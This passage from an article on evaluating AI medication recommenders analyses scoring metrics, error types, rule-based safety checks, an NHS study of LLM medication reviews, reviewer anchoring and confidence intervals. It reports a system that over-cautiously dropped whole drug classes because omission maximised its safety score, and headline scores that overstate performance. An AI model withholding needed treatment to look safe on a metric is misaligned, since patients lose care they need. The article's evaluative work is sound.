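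| 3 (type of action) | Antithrombotics; ACE inhibitors; strong diuretics | Antithrombotics; calcium channel blockers; strong diuretics | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 5 (ingredient) | Apixaban; ramipril; furosemide | Aspirin; amlodipine; furosemide | 1/5 = 0.20 |

At the top level, the prescription scores as perfect. At level 3, the aspirin counts as correct, because aspirin and apixaban are both antithrombotics. Aspirin is a poor substitute for preventing strokes in atrial fibrillation, so the table would hide what may be the most dangerous error in the prescription. Alteplase, which is used to dissolve clots in emergencies, is in the same class and would also count as correct. Grouping also hides duplicates. A patient who got both apixaban and warfarin, two anticoagulants that doctors should not normally combine, would have a single entry for antithrombotics.

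Level 3 is a common choice in research. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test SEMPA, a system in which one language model proposes a prescription and a second criticises it, for up to five rounds. Fixed rules then remove drugs that interact badly or that the patient should not have. The test compared SEMPA's prescriptions with the drugs patients received during 100 hospital stays recorded in MIMIC-IV.

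SEMPA's F1 was 0.730, against 0.463 for SafeDrug, an older model trained on prescriptions. That is an improvement of 57.7%, and the paper's abstract leads with it. The Jaccard overlap rose by only 1.5%, from 0.307 to 0.312. Jiang and colleagues explain that they calculated F1 by class and Jaccard by exact name, and warn against comparing the two. The formula linking the scores shows how much the classes contribute. With a Jaccard overlap of 0.312, SEMPA's F1 by exact name could be no higher than about 0.475. (SafeDrug proposes classes to begin with, so exact matching is harder on SEMPA.)

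Another result suggests that the class-level score overstates performance. The researchers tested Reflexion, in which a single model criticises its own drafts. It matched almost none of the reference drugs by name, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.01, and the researchers call it the worst of all. By class, however, its F1 was 0.515, which is better than SafeDrug's. A system can therefore score above 0.5 by class while naming hardly any of the right drugs, so the score is weak evidence that its prescriptions are sound.

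A tester can combine levels, using drug classes to pair a missed drug with its likely replacement and ingredients to decide whether the replacement is an error. A panel can list acceptable swaps in advance, such as one ACE inhibitor for another, and the tester can move only those onto the diagonal.

### When the reference is an old prescription

Drug recommenders are usually scored against hospital records, which penalises a system for improving on the doctor's prescription. In one SEMPA case, doctors had prescribed eight drugs to a 71-year-old with heart failure, diabetes, kidney disease and atrial fibrillation. SEMPA proposed nine, including seven of the eight, and replaced warfarin with apixaban because of its lower bleeding risk in kidney disease. Many doctors would now prefer apixaban here. When drugs are matched by exact name, the swap counts as both an omission and a commission, and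 the Jaccard overlap is 7/10, whereas keeping warfarin would have given 8/9.

Scoring against the same reference favors systems that recommend common drugs regardless of the patient. GAMENet, another of the older models that Jiang and colleagues tested, gave nearly all 100 patients the same list of 25 drugs. Its Jaccard overlap was 0.301, only 0.011 below SEMPA's. Many hospital patients get the same common drugs, so a fixed list of those drugs overlaps with most prescriptions about as well as a list fitted to the patient.

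Two language models that graded the prescriptions also missed this, and one gave GAMENet the highest overall rating of the four older models. The per-drug tables would have revealed it. For each of the 25 drugs, the "system: no" column would be almost empty, with sensitivity near 100% and specificity near zero. For every other drug, the "system: yes" column would be almost empty.

As with recorded diagnoses, the table counts a copied mistake as correct. If the doctor gave a heart failure patient a needless antibiotic, the table counts leaving it out as an omission. SEMPA's developers do not train the model on prescriptions, but past prescriptions still influence it. The system revises its own instructions by comparing its more and less successful cases, and it measures success partly by overlap with the old prescription. One resulting instruction is to strengthen broad antibiotic treatment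 for sepsis because 80% of successful cases included a particular combination. This may be good treatment, but the statistic mostly shows that doctors at the hospital used the combination. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the system's memory may collect biased or outdated prescribing patterns.

A blind review by clinicians can reduce the damage here too, as long as it includes prescriptions on which the doctor and the system agree. He and colleagues took a step in this direction by discarding consultations in which the doctor's recommendation was unsuitable for the patient.

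### Interaction rates

A drug–drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect of another or adds to its side effects. Checking for interactions needs no reference prescription, so it gives a second view of safety that doesn't depend on what the doctor did. The interaction rate is the share of pairs in a prescription that appear on a list of known interactions. A prescription of k drugs has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so:

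interaction rate = interacting pairs / [k(k − 1)/2]

SEMPA's drug interaction rate was 1.7%, compared with 7.6% for SafeDrug. SEMPA proposed an average of 19.5 drugs per patient and SafeDrug proposed 24.4, so these rates correspond to roughly three interacting pairs per patient for SEMPA and 22 for SafeDrug.

A prescription can have a low interaction rate and still be bad. Ramipril and furosemide can lower blood pressure too far when taken together, yet doctors often combine them for heart failure and monitor the patient. Suppose the list of interactions includes that pair but none of the system's pairs. The reference prescription for the invented patient then has a rate of 1/3 and the system's has a rate of zero, even though the system left the patient without an anticoagulant.

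An empty prescription also has no drug interactions. When Jiang and colleagues removed the critic from SEMPA, the interaction rate fell to zero, but the Jaccard overlap fell by 40%. The proposing model had switched to a short, very cautious list of drugs that did not cover the patient's diagnoses. Reports of an interaction rate should therefore include the number of omissions and the average prescription length.

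The source of the list also matters, because SEMPA removes interacting drugs by the same rules its developers used to score it, which makes a low interaction rate almost automatic. The developers also checked the results against two independent sets of criteria. The Beers criteria list drugs that are often unsuitable for people aged 65 and over, while STOPP/START lists both drugs to stop and drugs a patient should be taking. Compared with RETAIN, an older model, SEMPA proposed 61% fewer drugs flagged by Beers, triggered 58% fewer STOPP warnings, and covered 34% more of the drugs START recommends. The last figure is the most reassuring, because a system can't improve it by prescribing less. RETAIN was a weak baseline, though, with the highest interaction rate of the four older models.

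Some papers describe the rate as if it measured harm to patients. Liang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CIDGMed*, report that their model reduces side effects by 3.65%. They measure safety with a table of known interactions, and no patient took the proposed drugs.

### Sorting the failed prescriptions

An early error analysis shows how much a tester can learn just by comparing the two lists. He and colleagues trained a model to predict which of 70 drugs the doctor would recommend in an online consultation. It got the list exactly right in 296 of the 1,199 test consultations. They sorted the other 903 into five types:

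| Type of error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No drug proposed | 65 | 7.2% |
| Omissions only | 58 | 6.4% |
| Commissions only | 182 | 20.2% |
| Both, with at least one drug right | 299 | 33.1% |
| Both, with no drug right | 299 | 33.1% |

The invented patient belongs in the fourth row. He and colleagues attribute the last three rows, 86% of the errors, mainly to confusion between drugs with similar effects. The counts support this for at most two thirds of all errors. In the 182 cases with commissions only, the model proposed every drug the doctor chose, so the extra drugs replaced nothing. For the remaining 598, a table paired by drug class would show how many of the wrong drugs resembled the missing ones.

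The balance between the rows also depends on the probability threshold. The model proposed every drug it gave a probability above 0.5. A lower threshold would have left fewer patients without any drug and given more patients drugs they didn't need.

Liang and colleagues describe how a model can learn a commission from its data. They use letters for the diseases, but as an illustration, suppose that high blood pressure damages a patient's kidneys and the kidney disease then causes anaemia. Many patients in the records have all three conditions and take ramipril for high blood pressure and epoetin for anaemia. A model that learns only which conditions and drugs occur together will also link epoetin with high blood pressure and kidney disease. It may then propose epoetin for a patient who has those two conditions but no anaemia. Liang and colleagues add that feedback can amplify the error. A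 tester can look for it by counting how many of a drug's commissions are for patients who lack the condition it treats.

The SEMPA study goes further into causes. Jiang and colleagues read through the 23 of their 100 cases in which the Jaccard overlap was below 0.20, and found three main causes:

- **Rare diseases (9 cases).** SEMPA looks up similar past cases before it prescribes. When the diagnosis appeared fewer than three times in its memory, it found only general-purpose drugs and missed the one specific to the disease.
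- **Too much caution (8 cases).** The patient had damaged kidneys or a damaged liver, and the critic warned that a drug could make this worse. The proposing model then dropped the whole class of drugs when a lower dose would have been enough. The critic did not object, since leaving the drugs out gave the prescription the highest safety score.
- **Conflicting guidelines (6 cases).** Beers and the first-line guidelines for intensive care disagree about some treatments, such as benzodiazepines for patients with delirium. The two models went back and forth until they ran out of rounds, and the final prescription was ambiguous.

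These causes would produce different patterns in a table paired by class. A rare disease should produce an omission of a specific drug together with commissions of common ones. Excess caution should raise the counts in the "nothing proposed" column for drugs that can harm the kidneys or liver, mostly among patients with organ damage. Errors from conflicting guidelines are harder to identify because both treatments may sometimes be defensible. A panel would have to judge each of these cases before anyone counts an error.

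The researchers chose the 23 cases for their low overlap, which limits what the cases can show. Low overlap means that SEMPA's recommendations differed from the doctors' prescriptions, and in some of those cases SEMPA's may have been right. The researchers also excluded dangerous prescriptions with high overlap. If SEMPA matched nine of a doctor's ten drugs and added one that could kill the patient, the Jaccard overlap would be 9/11, or 0.82, and the researchers would not have read the case. To find such prescriptions, a tester should also select cases by the drugs involved, whatever the overlap, starting with those in which the system added a high-risk drug such as an anticoagulant, insulin or an opioid.

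## Tracing a wrong drug suggestion to its cause

A system can propose a wrong drug because it has the wrong condition, or because it makes a mistake after getting the condition right. These errors need different fixes. Asking patients better questions won't help a system that recognises heart failure and still leaves out the diuretic. A tester can start by splitting the wrong drugs according to whether the condition label was correct. For the 200 invented cough patients, counting a missing or needless drug as wrong, this gives:

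| Condition label | Right drug | Wrong drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 150 | 16 | 166 |
| Wrong | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The system chose a wrong drug for 10% of the correctly labelled patients and 82% of the mislabelled ones. Of the 44 wrong drugs, 28 (64%) followed a wrong label. The other six mislabelled patients got the right drug. This could happen if the system labelled a heart failure patient as having a viral infection but still chose furosemide because the record mentioned swollen legs.

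### Running the case again with the correct condition

A wrong drug that follows a wrong label may have another cause, since some of these 28 patients might have got the wrong drug under any label. To find out, the tester replaces the wrong condition with the correct one, changes nothing else and runs the 28 cases again. Only the drugs that change depended on the label. Suppose the invented patients turn out like this:

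| Result with the correct condition | Patients | Cause of the original error |
|---|---|---|
| Right drug | 19 | The label |
| A different wrong drug | 3 | The label and the choice of drug |
| The same wrong drug | 6 | The choice of drug |

One of the last six might have a viral infection that the system labelled as pneumonia. The system recommends an antibiotic under either label because it was trained on consultations in which doctors often gave antibiotics for viral coughs. These six and the 16 patients whose label was correct from the start account for 22 wrong drugs that the label did not cause. Correcting every label would fix only 19 of the 44 errors, although 28 of them had a wrong label.

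In the rerun, nine of the 28 patients still got a wrong drug. At the 10% error rate for correctly labelled patients in the first table, only about three would have. In real data, a gap like this would suggest that patients who are hard to diagnose are also hard to treat, perhaps because they have several illnesses at once.

In a design like CLIN-LLM, the tester has to replace the label before the search, or the system will still be working from conversations about pneumonia. If a single language model has no separate label to replace, the tester adds the diagnosis to the case, using the same words for every patient.

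Two more reruns make the result easier to trust. The tester should repeat the 28 cases with their original, wrong labels, because some answers change between runs even when the input is the same. If two drugs change in that run, about two of the 22 changes above are probably due to chance. The tester should also rerun the six patients who got the right drug despite a wrong label, this time with the correct label, to check whether it makes their prescriptions worse.

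If many errors remain, the system may lack knowledge about drugs or fail to use it. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* tests this separately with RxQA, a set of 600 questions about medicines. Primary care doctors and AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, answered the questions with and without drug references. Even with references, AMIE got 73.8% of the easier questions right and the doctors got 67.4%. An error that disappears when the system can look things up probably came from missing knowledge, while one that remains is more likely to mean that the system misapplied what it found.

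### Errors that start in the record

Sometimes the system reasons correctly from wrong information. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch, the patients' body in England, found such errors in the work of AI scribes, programs that write up consultations. A recommender that reads such a record may propose a sensible drug for a condition the patient doesn't have. As with a wrong label, the tester checks for this by correcting the record and running the case again.

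Planting errors makes their effects easier to trace. Pétermann, Rigamonti and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety and Performance Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Imatinib*, which covers a cancer drug whose dose doctors can adjust based on its level in the blood. They simulated 60 patients and planted problems in most patients' data, such as a swapped day and month, a mistyped dose or a blood sample with the wrong timing. Rule-based software and a specialist pharmacist then each looked for errors and proposed doses. A confusion matrix of drug names would not help trace these errors, because the drug was imatinib for all 60 patients.

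The software and the pharmacist each detected 19 data errors, which gave the software a sensitivity of 53% (19 of 36) and the pharmacist 45% (19 of 42). The pharmacist's total was higher because six samples that the software could interpret counted as unusable for a person working by standard methods. The software wrongly flagged four of its 24 valid cases, and the pharmacist wrongly flagged none of 18.

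After the dose changes, 33 of the 60 patients were in the target range with the software's doses and 22 with the pharmacist's. But the software moved five patients who had started in the range out of it, while the pharmacist moved one. Pétermann and colleagues take these cases as a sign that the software's safety depends on the quality of its data. Rerunning the five cases without the planted errors would test this. The simulation probably favours the software somewhat, because the software calculates doses with the same kind of model that generated the patients.

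### What a table of drug names leaves out

Imagine that the recommender had given the invented patient with heart failure and atrial fibrillation exactly the three drugs in the reference: apixaban, ramipril and furosemide. The per-drug tables would show no errors and the Jaccard overlap would be 1. The prescription could still be dangerous in several ways:

| Type of error | Invented example | Check that would catch it |
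|---|---|---|
| Dose | Apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day for a patient who needs 5 mg | Dose rule using age, weight and kidney function |
| Interaction | Apixaban for a patient who already takes ibuprofen, which adds to the risk of bleeding | List of risky pairs, applied to old and new drugs together |
| Contraindication | Ramipril for a patient whose face and throat once swelled up on a similar drug | List of drugs to avoid with each condition or past reaction |
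| Duplication | Ramipril on top of enalapril, another ACE inhibitor | Search for two drugs from one class |
| Unsafe stopping | Advice to stop the beta-blocker bisoprolol today | List of drugs that need a gradual reduction or a replacement |

The tester needs the patient's existing drugs and history, as well as the new prescription, to catch the last four types of error, and should count each type separately. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) uses 100 prescriptions from a pharmacists' competition. The official answers cover 270 separate items, so a reviewer can get one part of a prescription right and another wrong.

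Doctors lower apixaban to 2.5 mg for atrial fibrillation when a patient meets at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level of at least 133 µmol/L (a sign of weak kidneys). One language model recommended the lower dose for a 68-year-old man because his creatinine was 135, though he met neither of the other conditions. A few lines of code that counted the conditions he met would have avoided this mistake.

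### Checking prescriptions against explicit criteria

Experts have written many such rules, including the Beers and STOPP/START criteria for older patients. British general practice has prescribing safety indicators, which combine a drug with a condition, another drug or a missing test. Examples are an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone with a peptic ulcer, and methotrexate without folic acid or without liver tests. The tester runs each rule on the patient's full list of drugs, including the system's proposals, and counts the violations by type. Like an interaction check, this needs no reference prescription.

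Some criteria are hard to turn into code. Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, give the example of statins for people aged 85 or over with "established frailty" and a short life expectancy. Hospital records rarely state either in a form that a program can use. Six physicians and a pharmacist rated 180 criteria from Beers, STOPP and a list for emergency departments, and kept 81 that dealt with serious risks and that a program could check from the record. They kept 62.5% of the Beers criteria but only 45.9% of the STOPP criteria, which more often depended on information from the bedside.

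The researchers then used GPT-4o to look for drugs that older emergency patients could stop taking. They split the task into two stages because GPT-4o had made simple mistakes when given all the criteria and drugs at once. In the first stage, GPT-4o was given only the patient's drugs and selected criteria that might apply. In the second, it used the patient's record to assess whether each drug fully met a criterion. Two medical students did the same for 626 drugs taken by 92 patients, and emergency physicians resolved the cases where the students' answers differed from the model's.

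Precision was 83% in the first stage and 47% in the second, so more than half of the recommendations to stop a drug were wrong. Part of the drop may reflect how few drugs actually needed stopping. A single score for the whole process would have hidden how well the first stage worked.

Socrates and colleagues sorted the model's errors into four types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Misreading the text | The model overlooked acetaminophen, although the STOPP list mentioned it by name |
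| Wrong medical fact | It knew that amlodipine is a calcium channel blocker but not that it treats high blood pressure |
| Faulty reasoning | It advised stopping warfarin because the patient's blood was slow to clot, which is what warfarin is for |
| Not enough information | It advised stopping an antidepressant that can disturb the heart rhythm, with no heart tracing or history of a problem |

Of the errors, 54.5% were traced to criteria with complicated conditions and exceptions, and 39.3% to unclear cases, such as those with missing information. Letting the model skip cases it was unsure about helped only slightly, because its stated confidence poorly predicted whether it was right. A tester could see how many second-stage errors began in the first stage by rerunning the second stage with the physicians' list of relevant criteria.

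The physicians reviewed only the drugs on which the students and the model disagreed, so any mistake that both made counts as correct, as in the myeloma study.

Explicit criteria also need checking against clinical judgment, because a tester who counts every violation as an error would blame the system for some reasonable prescriptions. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) turned ten prescribing safety indicators into database searches but dropped two because of mistakes in the code. A clinician reviewed 73 patients flagged by the other eight and agreed in 51 cases that the problem needed action. The clinician agreed in all 6 cases of verapamil or diltiazem in heart failure and all 9 cases of anti-inflammatory painkillers with a peptic ulcer, but in only 5 of 10 cases of methotrexate without liver tests.

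The indicators also miss most problems. The researchers sampled 95 patients who matched none of the indicators and estimate that about 42% of such patients had a problem that needed action. Experts have defined 56 indicators, so using more than eight would catch more problems, but each indicator can find only the problem it describes.

Adding rules can produce so many warnings that clinicians start to ignore them. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* reports that NHS England referred to this alert fatigue in January 2026, in a case where a disabled decision-support system may have contributed to a patient's death from a paracetamol overdose.

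### Real sources, wrongly applied

Some systems look up research and cite it, which adds another place where an error can start. One example is OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians. Its company says almost two thirds of American physicians actively use it. Jessica Bergsbaken, Paije Wilson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested its advice on medicines in a 2026 paper in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. According to UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug and, when asked about managing a miscarriage, summarised research that did not apply.

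The researchers ran their own queries and reviewed earlier work on the tool. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note by Wisconsin's health librarians, highlights their attention to errors in summarising sources, which other studies had largely left out. Selected queries can show that such errors happen, but not how often.

Checking that the references exist would not reveal these errors. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence and confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not test whether the sources supported the tool's claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 evaluations, found accurate citations but also errors of interpretation. The tool did best on structured questions that a guideline covers.

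For a system of this kind, the tester can score each recommendation in four steps:

1. Does the cited source exist?
2. Does the summary match it, including the numbers?
3. Does the source cover patients like this one?
4. Does the recommendation follow from it?

The miscarriage answer fails at step three. For the heart drug, the tester would compare the proposed dose with the dose in the source. If they differ, the system made the error while summarising. If the source also gives the high dose, the source may be wrong or may describe a different use of the drug.

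### Scoring medication reviews in stages

The NHS study by Normand and colleagues, first released in December 2025, used stage-by-stage scoring on real patients. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, lists it among new papers in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. The study tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The model, which could not look anything up, read a patient's coded record in date order, listed any problems with the patient's medicines, and proposed what to do.

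The records covered 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The researchers wanted to use past medication reviews as the reference, but the review codes carried almost no information. Doctors changed 30.8% of drugs within three months of a review that recorded a problem, and 30.2% after a review that recorded none. A clinician with expertise in medication safety reviewed each case instead.

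The researchers chose 300 patients. A hundred matched a safety indicator, and another hundred matched none but were similar to the first group in age, sex, number of drugs and contact with their doctor. The last hundred were other patients without an indicator, half of whom the system had flagged. The researchers removed 23 cases with poor data. In the remaining 277, the clinician found problems that needed action in 206 and none in 71.

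| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting that there is a problem | 206 of 206 (sensitivity 100%) |
| Recognising that there is no problem | 59 of 71 (specificity 83.1%) |
| Getting all the problems right | 121 of 206 |
| Proposing the right intervention, once all the problems were right | 71 of 121 |
| Fully correct output | 130 of 277 (46.9%) |

The first stage counted the system as correct if it raised any problem in a patient who had one, so it could have perfect sensitivity even though its output was fully correct for fewer than half of patients. The 130 fully correct outputs include 59 for patients who needed no action. Among the 206 patients who needed action, the output was fully correct for 71, or 34%.

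The system never got all of a patient's problems wrong. It was partly right for 85 patients. For 57 of them, it listed at least one false problem, and for the other 28, it listed only correct problems but missed at least one. At the last stage, the clinician rated 46 interventions as partly right and four as wrong.

The system scored much better on the safety indicators alone. Among 52 patients with a confirmed indicator problem, it found the problem in 43 and proposed the right action in 40. (The paper reports 51 confirmed cases in one table and 52 in another.) When it found the problem, it chose the right action 93% of the time, compared with 59% in the full review. An indicator describes one problem, often with an obvious remedy, while a full review may require weighing several problems against each other. A test based only on explicit criteria would therefore make the system look safer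 than it is.

Patients with more complicated care had worse results. On a composite score from 0 to 1, patients taking up to four drugs averaged 0.83 and those taking 15 or more averaged 0.65. Older patients and those with more illnesses also scored lower, but these groups overlap so much that the study could not separate their effects.

### Why the reviews failed

The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause:

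| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information is missing | 51 | Stopping a heart drug without finding out why the patient takes it |
| Following a guideline that doesn't suit the patient | 49 | Restarting preventive drugs near the end of life |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two tablet strengths that make up one dose as a duplicate |
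| Factual error | 25 | Stating that Monomil XL, a drug for angina, contains clopidogrel |
| Unsafe steps toward a sensible goal | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive pill before arranging an alternative |

A few of the study's 45 short case descriptions show how different the causes of wrong suggestions are. In one, an 80-year-old woman with heart disease, kidney disease and severe frailty had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker nine months earlier. The system flagged all four as missing and recommended restarting them. The clinician thought stopping them had been appropriate at the end of her life. A simple rule that looks for missing heart drugs would have made the same mistake.

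In other settings, too, advice can follow guidelines and still be harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 patient records from clinics in Kenya. The model's guidance matched local guidelines in all but 14 cases, but physicians found an actively harmful recommendation in 115. In at least 101 cases, then, the guidance matched the guidelines and still included a harmful recommendation.

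A second NHS patient, aged 39, had type 1 diabetes but no insulin on her record, and the system recommended starting it urgently. People with type 1 diabetes can't live long without insulin, so she must already have been getting it, probably through a hospital clinic whose prescriptions don't appear in the general practice record. The correct output was a question about whether she was already taking insulin. If someone had acted on the recommendation without checking, she could have received insulin twice.

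The third was a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation who took verapamil. The drug can make heart failure worse, and the system correctly identified the conflict, but it recommended stopping verapamil at once. She was taking it to control her heart rate, so the first step should have been to find a safer replacement with a specialist's advice. This was the only failure that the clinician said could cause severe harm.

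The researchers' instructions may have encouraged that answer. They asked the model for specific, decisive actions and did not count a referral to a specialist as an intervention unless the model also said what should happen. One of their examples of a good answer begins "Stop verapamil immediately", although it concerns an interaction with a different drug. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that asking for decisive action may have contributed to overconfidence. A tester could check this by rerunning the 51 overconfident cases with different instructions.

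The researchers conclude that the model mostly failed at applying medical knowledge in context, since only 25 of the 178 failures were factual. Other failures therefore outnumbered factual ones by about six to one, but that ratio depends on how the researchers sorted the cases. They describe the 30 failures about everyday practice as a gap in the model's basic knowledge, and counting those as factual errors would lower the ratio to about two to one. However, more knowledge would not have prevented all 30. In one case, the system told a woman taking 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets to stop the 1.25 mg tablets, when the two together made up her intended dose. The instructions had already explained that doctors often combine prescriptions this way.

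All five causes were inferred from the outputs, so they are informed guesses until someone tests them. For the woman with diabetes, a tester would add a line to her record saying that the hospital supplies her insulin. If the system then drops its recommendation, the missing information was the cause. The researchers made this kind of single-line edit for a different purpose, describing each patient in turn as White, Asian or Black. Average scores barely changed (0.472, 0.474 and 0.471), but similar averages don't prove that each patient got the same advice.

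The clinician's ratings suggest that, if nobody had checked the recommendations, 48.3% of failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. None seemed likely to cause death. These figures fit a total of 147 cases, not 178, so they are probably percentages of patients instead of separate failures. Normand and colleagues warn that the low harm may be due more to the task than to the system. Adjusting long-term medicines leaves more time to notice a mistake than emergency treatment does.

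### How far the reviewer followed the output

One clinician judged all 277 patients while looking at the system's answers, which could have anchored the judgments to those answers. The researchers estimated the effect of this anchoring by running the system ten times on each patient. If the clinician had decided independently, a new run should match the clinician's decisions about as often as the original run did.

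The system flagged the same patients again 96.4% of the time, but patients whom it had first cleared stayed clear only 62.9% of the time. Applying these rates to the clinician's decisions gives:

(206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) / 277 = 87.8%

The observed agreement was 95.7%, or 7.9 percentage points higher. Normand and colleagues treat the difference as the minimum effect of anchoring.

The gap may be larger. The calculation uses the 62.9% rate for all 71 patients without a problem, but the system had cleared only 59 of them and wrongly flagged the other 12. Those 12 would stay flagged 96.4% of the time, so a new run would correctly clear about 59 × 0.629 + 12 × 0.036 = 37.5 patients, not 44.7. That lowers the ceiling to 85.2% and widens the gap to 10.5 points.

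Some of this extra agreement may be legitimate, because the output can help the clinician notice a real problem they would have missed. The perfect sensitivity is harder to justify. It means the clinician found nothing wrong with any of the 59 patients the system had cleared, yet new runs flagged such patients more than a third of the time. Either those new flags were false alarms, or the clinician had overlooked some problems after seeing a reassuring answer. The estimate covers only whether a patient had any problem. Anchoring may also have raised the scores for individual problems and interventions, and therefore the 46.9% figure.

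The quality of the reviews also varied widely between runs. An automated scorer compared each run with a list built from the clinician's feedback, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between a patient's best and worst run averaged 0.55, and only 14% of patients had consistent scores. The scorer added little noise, since it gave nearly the same score when it regraded the same output. But the list came from feedback on a single output per patient, so the scorer could mark down a later run for raising a genuine problem that wasn't on the list.

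The same weakness affects the comparison with other models, which had to match a list that started from the main model's answers. The main model averaged 0.459, a smaller version 0.334, and MedGemma, which Google trained for medical use, 0.239. The lower scores also don't show whether the other models failed for the same reasons.

The coded records make the causes harder to separate. They contained no free-text clinical notes and only part of the patients' hospital care, so a decision that looks overconfident may have been reasonable given the available facts. A clinician who read the full notes might also have disagreed with some of the reference answers. gpt-oss-120b is now well behind the best models, so a current system could score very differently from its 46.9%, especially if it can look up drugs and ask for missing information. Normand and colleagues have published their code, so a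 team with similar records could repeat the test on a newer model. Two clinicians could write down each patient's problems before seeing the model's output.

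## How many cases are needed, and when the counts mislead

Repeating any of these studies with different patients would produce different counts. The invented recommender found 18 of 30 heart failures, but with another 30 patients it might have found 15 or 21. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA, the US medical device regulator, recommends an interval for every performance estimate. It generally does not accept a main analysis that ignores the uncertainty.

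### An interval for one rate

The textbook 95% interval for a rate p measured on n cases is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly in small tests. If a system gets 10 of 10 cases right, the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%, which leaves no room for uncertainty. For 9 of 10, the upper limit is 109%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. Even with 100 cases per test, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

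They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 18 of 30, the Wilson interval is (0.664 ± 0.187) / 1.128, or 42% to 75%. In Python, SciPy's `binomtest(18, 30).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` returns the same range. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Wilson for a single rate, and advises strongly against bootstrap (resampling) intervals for tests with fewer than 100 cases, because they were usually too narrow.

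These are the Wilson intervals for some of the rates in the cough table:

| Rate | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 166 of 200 | 83% | 77% to 88% |
| Sensitivity for viral infection | 108 of 120 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| Sensitivity for pneumonia | 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| Sensitivity for heart failure | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| Heart failure labelled as pneumonia | 9 of 30 | 30% | 17% to 48% |

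The figures that matter most for safety are the least certain. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, a tester needs roughly 370 patients with heart failure. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many cases.

### Cells with no errors

An error can still happen even if its cell in the matrix is empty. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. After n cases without the error, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is therefore about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three.

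To show that a fatal error occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, the tester needs about 3,000 cases with no such error. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 cases, and with two it rises to 6,300. (The tester should choose the number of cases and of permitted errors beforehand, because adding cases until the result looks good makes a false pass more likely.)

A system has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would get through 3,000 cases without an error only 22% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it would do so 74% of the time.

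The 3,000 cases must also be ones in which the error could occur. If the target is to send home fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients with heart failure, the test needs 3,000 patients with heart failure, and patients with viral infections don't count. In a clinic where 2% of coughing patients have heart failure, a random sample would need about 150,000 coughing patients to include that many.

The rule of three gives a one-sided limit. A two-sided Wilson interval is a little wider, so Normand and colleagues report a range of 98.2% to 100% for the NHS system's sensitivity of 206 out of 206, whereas the rule of three gives a lower limit of 98.5%.

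### Many runs of one case

These formulas apply only to independent cases, and repeated runs of one vignette are not independent. In the urology test described earlier, four models each gave 75 responses to emergencies and under-triaged none. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 4% on the under-triage rate, but the responses came from only 25 vignettes, each run three times. If a model always gives the same answer to the same vignette, the repeats add no information, and the limit for 25 cases is 12%.

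Most systems fall between these extremes. The design effect measures how much the repetition inflates the variance of a rate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per patient, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same patient. Every run counts as a new case when ρ = 0, while all of a patient's runs count as one case when ρ = 1.

Suppose that the 30 heart failure results came from only six patients, with five runs each, and that the system was right in 5, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0 of them. The total is still 18 of 30. At the average rate, each patient would have three correct runs, so the differences from average are 2, 2, 1, 0, −2 and −3. The clustered standard error that Bowyer and colleagues describe uses the squares of these differences:

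- Variance with clustering: (4 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 4 + 9) / 30² = 0.0244
- Variance if all 30 were independent: 0.6 × 0.4 / 30 = 0.0080
- Design effect: 0.0244 / 0.0080 = 3.1

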